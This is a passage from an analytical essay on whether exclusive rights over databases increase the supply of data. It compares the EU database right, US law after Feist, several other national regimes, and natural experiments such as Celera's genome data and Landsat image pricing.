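Because the threshold is low in some countries, the right also often covers databases that people would make without it. A database that costs €4,000 to make is unlikely to depend on 15 years of protection. Boyle lists databases that people went to court over, including a web page with 259 links to resources for parents and a collection of headings from local news.

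Some disputes concerned new products that drew on existing databases. In *Innoweb* (2013), the European Court of Justice ruled against a search engine that combined results from several websites selling second-hand cars. The search engine only displayed links to those websites, but the Court considered that it came close to a competing product that relied on their investment. Bitton and others had predicted that the right would hinder later compilers in this way. The Gale counts do not show how many such products people abandoned or never attempted.

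The surveys found only modest costs for existing users. In the consultants' survey, 48% of users reported no additional costs from the right, 13% reported moderate costs, and none reported high costs. Users worried more about prices and contract terms. The Commission also found no significant case of the right blocking access to data, which it attributed partly to the Court's narrow reading of the right. But a survey of existing users will miss anyone who gave up on a project because of the right.

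### What happened when by-products lost protection

The 2004 rulings on sports data took protection away, so they test whether losing the right reduces supply. Maurer, Hugenholtz and Onsrud found that most early cases under the new right concerned by-product databases that would have existed anyway, such as telephone numbers, television schedules and concert times. If so, the owners should have kept producing these databases after losing protection.

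The British Horseracing Board had planned to license its database and valued the income at £100 million a year, according to Pinsent Masons. The rulings ruined that plan, and commentators expected football's governing bodies to lose a substantial sum as well. In 2018 the Commission observed that football leagues still produced fixture lists and racing companies still produced racing data.

The lists did not depend on licence fees, as one would expect of by-products. A racing authority might have spent such fees on more races, which would have generated more data. But the fees would then have subsidised racing, and a right over data is a roundabout way to do that.

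The Commission noticed that the fixture lists still existed but did not measure whether they had become less accurate or appeared later. More importantly, a league needs its fixture list anyway, so its behavior is weak evidence of what an independent publisher would do without protection. The result supports the Court's decision to exclude by-products, but it does not show whether the right helps people who compile data for a living.

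Live match data would be a more demanding test, because someone has to pay staff to record each goal, pass and foul. In 2013 an English court held that the football authorities had a database right in the live data they collected, but representatives of German sport told the consultants that they could not claim the right in similar data. Researchers could learn whether protection matters when collection is expensive by comparing how much live data each country's leagues collected and how widely they released it.

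Public bodies have also claimed the right over data they would have gathered anyway. In France, local authorities relied on it to stop a website from reusing genealogical records, until the country's highest administrative court ruled against them in 2017. Practitioners told the Commission that authorities elsewhere had used it to block access to census data, official maps and traffic data. Taxpayers had presumably already paid for most of this data, so in these cases the right restricted its release without any obvious gain in production.

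### How large an effect could the counts have missed?

The Gale Directory is a crude measure of supply. It would count a legal archive with millions of documents and a short list of companies as one entry each. If the right led a publisher to double the size of its database or check the contents more carefully, the count would not change. The directory also does not distinguish between compiling data and releasing it.

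The count also mixes old databases with new ones. Fisher and colleagues found a first year of publication for only 4.3% of the entries, so the directory mostly shows what was on offer rather than what companies had recently made. It includes databases that ordinary copyright protects in both Europe and the United States, and it may omit maps, which can be databases under European law but might not be listed as such. The series has no figures for 2005 to 2007, the years that would show how the industry first reacted to the Court's rulings.

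Comparing Europe with the United States removes some of these problems. If Gale listed more databases everywhere because it hired more editors, for example, the ratio between the two would stay about the same. But the United States is an imperfect comparison group because the two industries serve largely different markets. In 2013 the directory listed 7,045 American databases with data about North America, but only 92 from the European Union. A boom in American demand could therefore widen the gap without any change in European law. The web also arrived in the same years as the right, and there is no reason to think it affected both industries at the same speed.

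In 2002 there were 33 European entries for every 62 American ones, a ratio of 0.53. By 2004 there were 24 for every 72, a ratio of 0.33, which is a fall of about 37%. All 15 countries had adopted the right before 2002, so its introduction cannot have caused the fall directly, although a delayed effect is possible. If the ratio can move by more than a third in two years for other reasons, it cannot show whether the right raised or lowered European production by 10% or 20%.

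The raw European count is no more precise. A 10% increase on the 1998 figure would be about 309 databases, but the count rose by 993 over the next three years and then fell by 990 over the following three. An effect of 309 could easily go undetected among changes that large.

If the right had permanently doubled European production, Europe should have gained visibly on the United States. European companies produced about 15% of commercial CD-ROM titles and American companies 56% in 1992, when the Commission proposed the Directive partly to close that gap. In 2013 the Gale Directory still listed three American databases for every European one. The evidence therefore counts against the European Union's original prediction that investment would not take place without strong protection. It is of very little use for judging a more modest claim, such as that one database in ten would not exist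 without the right.

Even a proven 10% increase in the supply of databases would not show whether the right was worthwhile. Researchers would also need to know which databases would not have been made without it and what people had to pay for the rest.

### Why Europe kept the right

In 2005, according to Pinsent Masons, the European Commission set out four options. It could repeal the whole Directive, which would let each country return to its earlier law, or withdraw only the database right and keep the common copyright standard for creative databases. It could also amend the right to clarify its scope, or leave everything as it was. The Commission predicted that the database industry would strongly resist either form of repeal. It invited comments until March 2006 and ultimately changed nothing. Boyle argues that politics overrode the evidence.

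Fisher and colleagues told the Commission in 2018 that it should again consider abolishing the right, but also gave reasons for caution. Publishers said they valued the right, and the consultants had no reason to doubt them. Without it, compilers would fall back on contracts and on unfair competition laws, which differ from country to country. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects intellectual property, so the EU might have to let existing rights run until they expired.

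The consultants suggested several reforms short of abolition. One would protect only databases that their makers had registered. Another would cut the term to five years but let makers renew it if they registered the database and deposited a copy. A third would require owners to license any database whose contents were not available from another source. Registration would limit the right to people who wanted it enough to apply. Participants at the Brussels workshop pointed out that it would also make it possible to count protected databases, which would fill one of the largest gaps in the evidence.

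The Commission decided against all of these changes. It found that everyone it had consulted valued having the same rules across Europe, and that the right caused few serious problems now that the Court had narrowed it. It judged limited reform largely disproportionate and said that anything more ambitious would need a stronger case. These are reasons to keep a familiar, harmless law, but they do not show that it increases the supply of data, which was the main economic argument for creating it.

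As cars, factory machines and household devices began to record large amounts of data automatically, lawyers disagreed about whether the database right covered it. On the usual reading of the 2004 rulings, a machine that generates readings is creating data, so its cost does not count toward the investment the right requires. But in 2010 Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted a motorway company's right in a database of toll records, because the company had invested in recording and processing information about vehicles that were already on the road. If other courts took the same view, a carmaker might use the right to keep a car's data from independent repair shops.

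In 2017 the Commission raised the possibility of a new right for producers of machine-generated data. Instead, the European Union's Data Act of 2023 lets people who use a connected product obtain the data it generates and share it with others. Under Article 43, the database right does not apply to data obtained from or generated by a connected product or related service that the Act covers. Manufacturers therefore cannot use the right to block this access.

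The Act has applied only since September 2025, so it is too early to tell whether it has affected how much data manufacturers collect. It will probably be a weak test anyway, because most lawyers already thought that raw machine data had no protection. Manufacturers also need much of this data to run their products, so they have a reason to collect it without an exclusive right, just as the football leagues had a reason to draw up fixture lists.

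The Commission also held a consultation on copyright in 2026. Consultations can show who wants stronger or weaker rights, as the 2017 one did, but they are a poor way to measure how many databases a right has added. There is no direct count either, because Europe still has no register of the databases its right protects.

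## Countries that protected a compiler's labour, and countries that did not

The United States, Britain, Australia and Canada all once protected compilers' labour and have since dropped or replaced that protection, so their histories could help show whether it increases the supply of data. Judges explained each change at length, but hardly anyone measured what happened to output. The United States has the best figures, but even those need to be interpreted cautiously.

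### The United States on both sides of 1991

Before *Feist* ended copyright for mere labour, the law varied by region because the regional federal appeals courts, called circuits, disagreed. In 1976 Congress defined a protected compilation as one with an original selection or arrangement. According to a 1997 report by the U.S. Copyright Office, some circuits then gave up the "sweat of the brow" doctrine, while others went on applying it.

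The Second Circuit, which covers New York, had decided the 1922 case about the man who walks the streets collecting names, but by 1986 it was refusing copyright to a publisher that gathered facts about bonds due for early repayment. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, changed its position in a similar way. But *Database Protection in the Digital Information Age* (McManis, 2001) recounts that, also in 1986, the Eighth Circuit sided with the legal publisher West when its rival Lexis wanted to show West's page numbers. Circuits on both sides still protected directories, so *Feist* shocked publishers of telephone books everywhere, but compilers of other facts in New York had already lost much of their protection.

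Bitton (2008), in *Feist, Facts, and Functions*, concludes that the *Feist* ruling completed a gradual change in the law rather than making a sudden one. Boyle goes further in *An evidence free zone*, writing that most of the country had clearly left unoriginal databases unprotected since 1979. That is too strong, because the Copyright Office registered compilations based on labour alone until the late 1980s. Still, a comparison of output before and after 1991 measures the effect of a smaller legal change than the fame of the case suggests.

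The most quoted figures come from the Gale Directory:

| | 1991 | 1997 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | 7,637 | 10,338 | 35% |
| Files in those databases | 4 billion | 11.2 billion | 180% |
| Files per database (calculated) | about 520,000 | about 1.08 million | 107% |

Bitton gives the rise in files as 180% in her text and 280% in a footnote. The correct figure is 180%, because the number of files grew from 4 billion to 11.2 billion, which is 280% of the original number.

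More seriously, Bitton presents the figures as growth in the American industry, but they are almost certainly worldwide totals. Her article puts American entries at about 6,000 in 1996, and McManis cites testimony to Congress that the United States made 64.2% of the world's databases, which would be about 6,600 of the 10,338. So the table shows that world output kept growing after the largest producer stopped protecting labour, but not how much of the growth was American. Bitton's figures for the United States alone start in 1996, five years after *Feist*, and rise by about a third, from 6,000 entries to over 8,000 in 2004.

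Tyson and Sherry, the economists who argued for a new right on behalf of the industry, however, told Congress that the numbers of databases and producers had both grown much more slowly in the six years after *Feist* than in the six years before. They called this evidence inconclusive but consistent with the ruling having discouraged investment.

One would also expect growth to slow as any industry matures. If companies add 600 databases every year, the total grows by 20% a year when it stands at 3,000 but by only 8% when it stands at 7,500. To attribute the slowdown to the ruling, one would have to show that growth slowed more in the United States than elsewhere, or more among databases that had lost protection than among those that had not.

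The growth in companies' share of database production over the same years is also evidence against a serious loss of incentive. McManis reports that governments, universities and other non-profit bodies made 78% of databases in the late 1970s and companies made 22%. By 1997 the proportions had reversed. Companies have to recover their costs, while public bodies often do not, so we would expect companies to leave first if copying had made the business unprofitable. However, much of the shift probably happened before 1991, and McManis gives no figure for that year.

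Supporters of a right could point to real losses. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Database Protection And Access Issues, Recommendations* (1998) described cases since *Feist* in which competitors had taken the contents of expensive databases to make rival products. In one, Warren Publishing lost a suit against a company it accused of copying its directory of American cable television systems. The court found no creativity in Warren's choice of entries, since it had tried to include every system. Copyright now protects a complete list less than a selective one, though the complete list is often worth more. Peters, the head of the Copyright Office, complained that the ruling had left unprotected some of the databases that cost the most to build.

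These cases prove that copying happened. They do not show that compilers gave up, and Warren kept publishing its directory for many years afterwards.

Bitton finds the evidence on both sides inconclusive. She says supporters of a right rely on lost lawsuits and speculation, and will not publish piracy figures for fear of revealing which databases are easy to copy. Opponents cite the health of the "copyright industries", which include films and software, or isolated figures for databases after 1991. She complains that neither side compares growth with the years before *Feist*. This is a little unfair to Tyson and Sherry, whom she quotes making that comparison, though she is right that they did not analyse the numbers closely.

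Her conclusion is right for effects of moderate size. But it is too cautious about the claim that companies will not invest without protection for their labour, because American companies plainly did invest without it.

### A comparison nobody has made

The split between circuits could have provided a better test than the national totals, because courts in different parts of one country applied different rules at the same time. No study appears to have compared them. The closest evidence is a remark by the legal scholar Jessica Litman, which the book chapter *The Effect of Feist in the US Database Market* quotes in a footnote. Litman observed that customers in New York and California had an abundance of online databases even though their circuits were hostile to copyright in facts. The chapter concludes that sweat of the brow played a "questionable role" in encouraging production.

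But Litman was describing where people could buy databases, not where companies made them. A company in Minnesota could sell to lawyers in Los Angeles, and it might sue a copier in any of several courts. A national database therefore could not usefully be assigned to one circuit.

A proper study would need databases with local markets, such as city business guides or regional property listings, and yearly counts for each circuit starting several years before 1991. It would have to treat telephone directories separately, since they had protection almost everywhere. It would then compare how growth changed in circuits that had protected labour with how it changed in those that had not. Suppose annual growth fell from 10% to 6% in the first group and from 9% to 7% in the second. The first group's growth fell by two points more, and the loss of protection might account for that difference. Old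 printed directories and library catalogues could perhaps supply the counts.

### Westlaw and Lexis

The prices investors paid for legal databases are a different kind of evidence. Reed Elsevier bought Lexis-Nexis for $1.5 billion in 1994, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Thomson to Buy Online Firm*. Two years later Thomson bought West, the owner of Westlaw, for $3.4 billion, according to the company profile *West Group*. Both buyers knew by then that American copyright did not cover unoriginal compilations.

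The investments were profitable. *An evidence free zone* reports a profit margin of over 26% for Thomson's legal division in the first quarter of 2004 and 22.8% for LexisNexis in 2003, both well above the average for their parent companies. The two companies led the campaign for a database right in the United States. Boyle advises regulators to hesitate when a business with a margin above 20% asks for a monopoly.

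The purchases are good evidence that a database business can be worth billions without a right in its raw contents, but weaker evidence about whether firms would compile the data without one. Thomson and Reed Elsevier were buying collections that already existed, some of them begun when the law gave compilers more protection. Ordinary copyright also covered much of what they bought, including the summaries that West's editors write for each case. In 1996 West still claimed copyright in its page numbers, supported by the Eighth Circuit's decision, and the Second Circuit did not reject that claim until 1998.

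High margins also don't prove that copying was harmless, since they can come from a lack of competitors. When Thomson bought West, the U.S. Department of Justice sued and proposed a settlement that required Thomson to sell more than 50 products with annual sales of about $72 million and to license West's page numbers to other publishers for a capped fee. Two big suppliers with decades of material and trained customers can charge high prices regardless of database law, so a small company considering its first database can't infer much from their profits.

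### Why Britain led Europe

Britain protected a compiler's labour and had the largest database industry in Europe, and its example impressed the drafters of the European database right. At the time, a committee of the British Computer Society used Britain's position to argue against weakening the law. But Bitton quotes the committee's comment that it did not suggest this position was "a direct consequence" of strong protection.

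There are at least two other explanations. British publishers could sell English-language databases worldwide, and the City of London's banks, brokers and insurers were a large domestic market for business information. Reuters, for example, had been selling on-screen exchange rates to currency dealers since 1973. Dealers pay for current rates and have no use for a copy of yesterday's, so this part of the industry had little need for copyright in its facts.

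Comparing other countries provides a rough test. In 1997 the U.S. Copyright Office listed Ireland and the Netherlands, along with Britain, as countries that required less originality for copyright than the new Directive would. McManis names the nine countries besides the United States that had more than 100 databases in the Gale Directory at about that time. Combining the two sources gives the following picture.

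| Country | Protection for labour before 1998 | English-speaking | More than 100 databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ireland | Yes | Yes | No |
| Netherlands | Yes, to some extent | No | Yes |
| Sweden, Denmark, Finland | Short-term right for catalogues | No | No |
| Germany, France, Italy, Spain | Generally no | No | Yes |

The pattern does not support the claim that protection increases supply, but it doesn't refute it either, because the list isn't adjusted for population. Britain had about 16 times as many people as Ireland, so if Britain had fewer than about 1,600 databases, Ireland could have matched its output per head and still fallen below 100. The Netherlands is the best evidence for protection, since it reached 100 with far fewer people than Spain or Italy. But it was also a rich trading country with many English speakers, which could also explain its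 output.

A study for the European Commission compared how much software and databases contributed to each economy in 2000. Britain came first, followed by Sweden, France, the Netherlands, Italy and Germany. Here too, the countries that protected labour or catalogues are scattered among the others in the ranking, and software probably makes up far more of the totals than databases do.

The British record after 1998 does not show which explanation is right. Britain had to replace copyright for databases that involved only labour with the new 15-year right, and British output kept rising until 2003, according to figures that Bitton reproduces. This is hard to count as growth under weaker protection, because British compilers probably noticed little difference. The old copyright had a far longer term, but few compilers make investments that depend on sales 50 years away, and an owner who keeps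 updating a database can renew the European right anyway.

The United States is the most telling comparison because it shared Britain's language and also had a large financial centre. Its database industry was much larger than Britain's both before and after *Feist*, so English and a rich home market can evidently support a big one without protection for labour. Whether protection added anything in Britain is still unknown, but a breakdown of British databases by subject would help to answer this. Britain's lead should be concentrated in financial data if the City explains it, but greatest in catalogues and reference lists if protection does, because these go out of date slowly and are easy to copy.

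Brexit has created another opportunity to test whether protection increases supply. Databases that British companies have made since the start of 2021 qualify for a British database right but not for the European one, and the reverse is true for companies in the EU. British compilers that sell mainly in the EU have therefore lost protection for new databases in their main market, while those that sell only in Britain are unaffected. Nobody seems to have compared the two groups yet.

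### Australia and Canada

Australia protected compilers' labour, then stopped doing so within eight years. In *Desktop Marketing Systems v Telstra* (2002), the Full Federal Court held that a company had infringed copyright by making CD-ROMs out of Telstra's telephone directories. The court found that the labour and expense of collecting the listings were enough to justify protection, whereas *Feist* had reached the opposite conclusion on nearly the same facts.

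*IceTV v Nine Network* (2009) concerned an electronic guide to television programmes sold by IceTV. IceTV's staff predicted each week's schedule from past ones and corrected the predictions against published guides, which included the times and titles of Nine's programmes. The High Court found no infringement, because Nine's effort had gone into deciding what to broadcast and when, and writing down the result took little originality. The judges also warned lower courts to be careful with the reasoning in the *Desktop* case.

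In *Telstra v Phone Directories Company* (2010), the Federal Court applied the same reasoning to telephone directories and found that Telstra had no copyright in them. Computers had done much of the work of arranging the listings, and the judge could not find human authors who had contributed anything original to the finished form. An appeal failed later that year. Australia has never introduced a separate database right.

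In principle, Australia's withdrawal of protection is a cleaner test than the American one, because a single national rule was reversed within a known period. But the only evidence is case law, as there is no published series of Australian databases that would show whether companies compiled fewer of them after 2009. The cases do not show this either, for the same reason as *Feist*. Nine needed a schedule to broadcast, and Telstra's licence required it to produce a telephone directory, so neither could have stopped creating the data when it lost copyright.

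The rulings had one visible benefit, which was to let IceTV keep selling a guide to the programmes of several networks. The stations in the Magill case had blocked this kind of combined product.

New Zealand would make a reasonable comparison with Australia, because its courts continued to accept labour or skill as a basis for copyright and the two economies have a good deal in common. A researcher could count trade directories, price guides and similar products in both countries from about 2003 to 2015. The spread of smartphones and the collapse of printed directories would affect both countries, so the difference between them might reveal the effect of the law. Because the counts would be small, only a large effect would be visible.

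In *Tele-Direct v American Business Information* (1997), Canada's Federal Court of Appeal refused copyright in the way a publisher had compiled its yellow pages listings. McManis notes that the court called *Feist* and other American decisions "useful guides". In *Should Canada Enact a New Sui Generis Database Right?* (2002), Freedman urged Canada to adopt a version of the European system. He thought uncertainty about copyright made compilers spend too much on lawyers and security, but he conceded that there was little empirical analysis of how any of the available rules would affect new industries.

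The Supreme Court of Canada settled the country's standard for copyright originality in *CCH Canadian v Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004). It rejected sweat of the brow as a basis for protection, but it also thought the American demand for creativity went too far. A work must result from an exercise of skill and judgment that is more than mechanical. A compiler can meet this test by judging which cases belong in a collection, but not by typing up every entry in a register.

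Canada therefore weakened protection in 1997 and perhaps restored a little in 2004. These legal changes were not clear-cut, and again no one has published the output figures needed to compare the periods before and after. McManis's list shows only that both Canada and Australia had more than 100 databases in the late 1990s, when Australia still protected labour and Canada had just stopped.

### What compilers used instead

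Compilers in these countries found other ways to protect their data. The U.S. Copyright Office found that American publishers responded to *Feist* mainly by adding creative material to their databases, writing stricter contracts and introducing technical locks.

The first was the least useful. A publisher can add summaries or reviews to a list, so that a rival must separate the free facts from the protected text. Some customers like the additions, but someone who wants every cable company in Ohio gains nothing from a creative selection, and a creative arrangement makes a fact harder to find. The Copyright Office warned that such additions could also raise the price. This is a small example of the law changing what compilers spend money on without changing whether they compile.

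Contracts gave compilers more protection. Lexis-Nexis let subscribers search its databases but allowed them to store or redistribute the results only within narrow limits. Dun & Bradstreet, which sells information about companies, did not let customers put its data into any database for a third party. It took particular care with sensitive records such as bankruptcy filings, and investigated customers before supplying them.

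American courts have enforced such terms. ProCD combined more than 3,000 telephone directories on CD-ROM, and its licence restricted buyers to non-commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and resold the listings online for less than ProCD charged businesses. *Feist* gave him a strong defence against a copyright claim, but in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) the Seventh Circuit ruled that the licence in the box bound him.

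That licence let ProCD charge businesses more than households, and charging different prices can widen access. In the earlier trade directory example, a compiler that could forbid resale could also sell cheaper copies to the 5,000 firms that would not buy at $15. The Copyright Office found that many publishers charged universities a small fraction of the commercial price.

Publishers backed up their contracts with technical measures. Lexis-Nexis cut off users who downloaded more than their limit. One Dun & Bradstreet CD-ROM held ten million encrypted records, and a customer could open 300 of them before paying extra. In 1997 publishers still regarded encryption as expensive and awkward, and none that spoke to the Copyright Office was prepared to rely on technology alone.

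A subscriber also pays for the next update and for services tied to the data. A lawyer needs to know whether a court overturned a decision last week, and Westlaw and Lexis both sell tools that check. A copier who wants current data has to keep copying, which is easier to notice and block than copying once. But the compiler of a historical catalogue has few updates to sell.

All of these defences have drawbacks, mainly that they limit the release of data. The Copyright Office reported that some publishers supplied CD-ROMs only to institutions that seemed unlikely to leak them, because a contract does not bind a stranger who finds the customer's disc. A right that bound everyone might have persuaded these publishers to sell more widely. But contracts also often prohibit things that the law allows, such as copying a few facts.

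A holder can control data without copyright, as Toronto's real estate board did. The board ran a database of homes for sale and used its rules for members to stop online brokers from displaying data such as past sale prices. In 2017 the Federal Court of Appeal found that the board had no copyright in the database. The data was released only because the court also upheld an order against the restrictions under competition law.

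### When less protection means more control

Ryanair sued PR Aviation in the Netherlands over a website that compared the prices of budget flights and took some of its data from Ryanair's site. To reach the data, a visitor had to tick a box accepting Ryanair's terms, which prohibited automated copying for commercial purposes. The Dutch appeal court did not find that Ryanair had invested enough in a database to qualify for the European database right, and it found no copyright infringement.

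The Database Directive guarantees lawful users certain freedoms that no contract can remove. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the European Court of Justice held that these freedoms apply only to databases protected by copyright or the database right, rejecting PR Aviation's argument that it was entitled to them as a lawful user. The owner of a database with neither protection may therefore restrict its use by contract as far as national law permits.

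Oddly, an owner that invested less in its database can enforce a stricter contract. Suppose two websites each list 10,000 fares and forbid customers to reuse any of them, but only the first has the database right. If a customer copies 50 fares from the first, the website cannot enforce the ban, because the customer took an insubstantial part. The second website could enforce its ban against the same copying.

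The second owner is worse off in one respect, because its terms bind only people who have agreed to them. A company that copied the fares from PR Aviation, for example, would have made no agreement with Ryanair. But if a website can make every visitor tick a box to accept its terms, a contract may protect it nearly as well as the right would.

American compilers had no database right, but they did have enforceable contracts, passwords and paying subscribers, which complicates the comparison between countries. Their success shows that these substitutes were enough to support a large industry. No country has tried letting anyone copy everything, so the comparison cannot show whether compilers would do equally well under those conditions.

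### Narrower rules in East Asia

Japan, South Korea and China have experimented with rules that target the way someone takes data. Under a pure rule of this kind, the holder can sue someone who obtained the data by improper means or used it to compete unfairly, but does not own the data and cannot object to other uses. Reichman and Samuelson had recommended something similar for the United States.

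Japan began with a general rule. Since 1993 its unfair competition law has protected each product from close imitation by competitors for three years, and McManis thought this protection might cover databases sold on disc. In 2001 the Tokyo District Court also held a company liable for copying a rival's database of car specifications, although the database was not creative enough for copyright.

A more specific rule took effect in July 2019. It protects what the law calls "shared data with limited access", which means technical or business information that a company accumulates in significant quantity, manages electronically, and regularly provides to particular recipients. Sensor readings pooled by carmakers would be an example. The holder can sue for an injunction and damages against someone who gets the data by fraud or hacking, or against a recipient who abuses it for unfair gain. The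 rule carries no criminal penalties and excludes information that the public can already get free of charge.

The Japanese rule was written for data that the holder shares, whereas the European right rewards investment whether or not the maker publishes anything. Trade secret law could already protect data that Japanese companies kept to themselves. The new rule is meant to reassure a company that would like to sell data to ten customers but fears that one of them will pass it on. If it works, it should increase the release of data more than its compilation. There is little evidence so far on whether it works, because reported judgments under it are scarce and no study seems to have measured its effect on how much data Japanese companies share.

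South Korea has both kinds of law. Since 2003 its Copyright Act has given database makers an exclusive right if they have invested substantially. This right resembles the European one but lasts only five years. In 2022 South Korea added a rule, similar to Japan's, against the improper taking of commercial data.

The hotel-booking company Yanolja accused a rival booking company of using software to collect hotel information from its servers. In 2022 the Supreme Court acquitted the rival's staff of criminal charges, partly because prosecutors had not shown that the staff copied a substantial part of the database. In the civil case, however, the courts awarded Yanolja a billion won, then worth roughly $750,000, for unfair competition. Conduct could therefore be unlawful without infringing the exclusive right. Comparing Korean databases from before and after 2003 with those in Japan, which has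 no such right, could help measure the right's effect on production, but no estimate has been published.

China previously relied on a general clause against unfair competition, which courts applied in many cases about scraped websites. The revised law, in force since October 2025, specifically prohibits a business from using fraud, coercion, the circumvention of technical controls or other improper means to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds, where this harms the holder and disrupts competition. A year is too short to see any effect on supply, particularly as the courts were already granting similar protection.

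Since late 2022, local governments in China have run pilot schemes in which companies register collections of data and receive a certificate. The certificate can serve as evidence but does not by itself create an exclusive right. In 2024 a Beijing court accepted one as preliminary proof that Datatang held a collection of Mandarin speech recordings made for training AI. Datatang had released part of the collection for non-commercial use, so that part was no longer secret, but the court still treated a rival's distribution of the recordings as unfair competition. A company in Datatang's position can therefore publish a sample without giving up all control over it, which gives it some encouragement to release data.

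A rule that leads to few lawsuits has not necessarily failed. Bitton notes that manufacturers have hardly used a 1998 American law protecting boat hull designs. She allows that the law may still have deterred copiers, but nobody can tell without data on the industry. She also points out that after Congress created a special right for computer chip layouts in 1984, the chip industry relied almost entirely on patents.

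China's registers at least provide a count, which Europe lacks. The pilots have issued thousands of certificates. But companies can also use a certificate as security for a bank loan, so some will register data they have held for years. The number of certificates may therefore rise quickly without anyone compiling more data.

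## Natural experiments on control over data and works

A national count of databases depends on many things besides legal rights, including the spread of the web, demand for data and how thoroughly databases are counted. A natural experiment avoids much of this noise by following individual items, such as genes, books or satellite images, when an event changes the rules for some but not for comparable others. Influences that affect both groups over the same period largely cancel out.

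The split between American circuits would have allowed the same kind of comparison, which economists call difference-in-differences. Researchers measure how much each group changed after the rules changed, and attribute the difference between the two changes to the rules. The groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that they would have changed by the same amount if the rules had stayed the same. This assumption is more plausible for thousands of genes than for Europe and the United States.

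The method also has two limitations. If a restriction leads a scientist to study one gene instead of another, the gap between the groups widens even though total research stays the same. The comparison also misses anything that affects every item equally, such as a company's decision to enter the field. Both problems arise with Celera, the closest case to a right over compiled data.

### Celera and the human genome

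The publicly funded Human Genome Project began work on sequencing human DNA in 1990. From 1996, its laboratories had to post new data online within 24 hours. Celera, a company led by the scientist Craig Venter, started its own sequencing in 1999 and stopped in 2001, when it published an incomplete draft. The public project continued, and by 2003 it had also sequenced every gene in Celera's draft.

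Until then, Celera used contracts to control the genes that it alone had sequenced, 1,682 of the 27,882 known genes. Anyone could view the data for free after agreeing not to redistribute it or use it commercially, and academics could use it for non-commercial research. Drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, and anyone who wanted to use the data commercially had to negotiate a licence. These customers knew that the same data would be free within two years, but Venter explained that they "didn't want to wait for it".

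Celera's control over a gene ended when the public project sequenced that gene too. Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, used this fact to measure how control affected later research. She compared Celera's genes with 2,851 other genes that the public project sequenced in the same year. Between 2001 and 2009, scientists published an average of 1.2 papers linking each Celera gene to a disease or other trait, compared with 2.1 for each of the other genes. By 2009, laboratories were using 3% of the Celera genes in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

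These raw gaps overstate the effect. Part of the public project had targeted genes of known medical value, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, so Celera's genes were less promising on average. When Williams adjusted for how many papers scientists had published on each gene before 2001, the gap in publications shrank from 0.88 to 0.33, and the gap in diagnostic tests shrank from 2.3 percentage points to 1.4.

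Earlier papers may not fully reflect a gene's promise, so Williams made two further checks. The first compared each gene with itself over time. While Celera controlled a gene, scientists published about 0.11 fewer papers a year on it, a drop equal to 45% of the average for all genes. Publications rose in the first year after control ended and then stayed near that higher level. If researchers had been holding back finished papers, publications would have risen only briefly.

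The second check compared only Celera's genes with one another. The public project re-sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the remaining 635 in 2003, and the number of earlier papers on a gene did not predict which group it fell into. Scientists soon published at a similar rate on both groups. But they had found links to traits for fewer of the genes that Celera had controlled for the extra year, and that group still lagged in 2009, when the data end. The pattern is consistent with scientists losing a year of research for each additional year of control and never making it up.

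Williams puts the overall loss at 20 to 30% of follow-on research and product development. After the adjustment for earlier papers, her individual estimates range more widely, from 15% fewer publications to a 35% lower chance that scientists had linked a gene to any trait, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. She also cites work by Fiona Murray and colleagues, who found that citations to papers on certain genetically engineered mice rose by 20 to 40% after DuPont's rights over the mice ended.

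Celera's control did so much damage, even though it was willing to sell licences, because companies seem usually to have negotiated with it only after doing the research. Suppose a company expects a new test to earn $10 million and to cost $6 million to develop. Before development, there is $4 million to share, and both sides gain from a deal. Afterwards, the $6 million is already spent, and Celera could demand most of the $10 million. A company that foresees this may not start. It could negotiate earlier, but it would have to describe its idea to Celera, which developed tests of its own and might copy it.

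Academics did not need a licence for non-commercial work, but some may also have avoided the data. One scientist told Williams she was unsure whether the ban on redistribution allowed her to share the data with her graduate students. Others hoped their research would lead to a product.

### What Celera may have added

Williams measured what happened to genes after someone sequenced them. Her study does not show whether the prospect of control increased the supply of sequenced genes, though there are good reasons to think it might have.

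The public project planned to finish in 2005. After Celera announced in May 1998 that it would sequence the whole genome within three years, the project moved its target up to 2003 and promised an early draft. Many observers credited Celera with this change. According to *How Intellectual Property Rights Affect Innovation* (2011), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of an earlier version of the study, being able to obtain intellectual property probably encouraged Celera to take part. If so, the right may have given scientists earlier access even to genes that Celera never controlled.

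The gain in speed would not have to be large to outweigh the harm. Celera controlled 1,047 genes for about one year and 635 for about two, or 2,317 gene-years in total. Spread across all 27,882 genes, that is one month per gene. Even if each year of control set research on a gene back by a full year, the gain would have exceeded the harm if Celera's entry made the average gene available more than a month sooner. This rough calculation treats all genes as equally valuable and leaves out the cost of two teams sequencing much of the same genome, the kind of duplication that Hirshleifer's argument about races predicts.

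No one knows how much Celera sped up the public project, or whether it would have entered without the power to restrict its data. The company also expected to earn money from patents and its own research. Williams therefore concludes only that, once Celera had entered, paying it a lump sum to release its gene data might have been better than letting it restrict access. She does not claim that science would have been better off without Celera. A government that wanted similar companies to enter in the future would have to make such payments predictable.

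Williams compares genes under Celera's control with genes in the public domain. But without enforceable contracts to restrict copying, Celera might have shown its draft only to a few trusted customers, as it had done with early subscribers before 2001. A free website with conditions attached releases more data than secrecy does.

Some scientists who avoided Celera's genes probably worked on others instead. Williams cites surveys in which biomedical researchers reported changing projects when they could not get the data or materials they needed. To the extent that scientists switched genes, total research fell by less than the gap between the two groups, and the harm was that they worked on their second choice.

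### The price of satellite images

Landsat satellites have recorded the Earth's surface since 1972. According to NASA, one image cost $200 in 1979. In 1985 the US government handed the programme to a private operator. The price rose from about $400 to $4,400, and buyers could not share their images. In 1995 the government took the programme back, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images with one another.

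Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, examined about 24,000 publications that used or mentioned Landsat. The number of such publications grew quickly before privatisation, stalled under the private operator, and began growing quickly again after 1995. Earth and environmental science as a whole showed no similar change.

Nagaraj and colleagues used gaps in the archive to test whether access caused the change. Because of clouds and technical faults, some places had many good images by 1985 and others had few. Cheaper images should make more difference where there are more to buy. After 1995, publications about well-covered places roughly tripled relative to those about poorly covered places, and the chance that a place had any publication in a given year rose by about half. The results held when the researchers excluded China, where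 science was expanding rapidly, and when they allowed for new images arriving after 1995.

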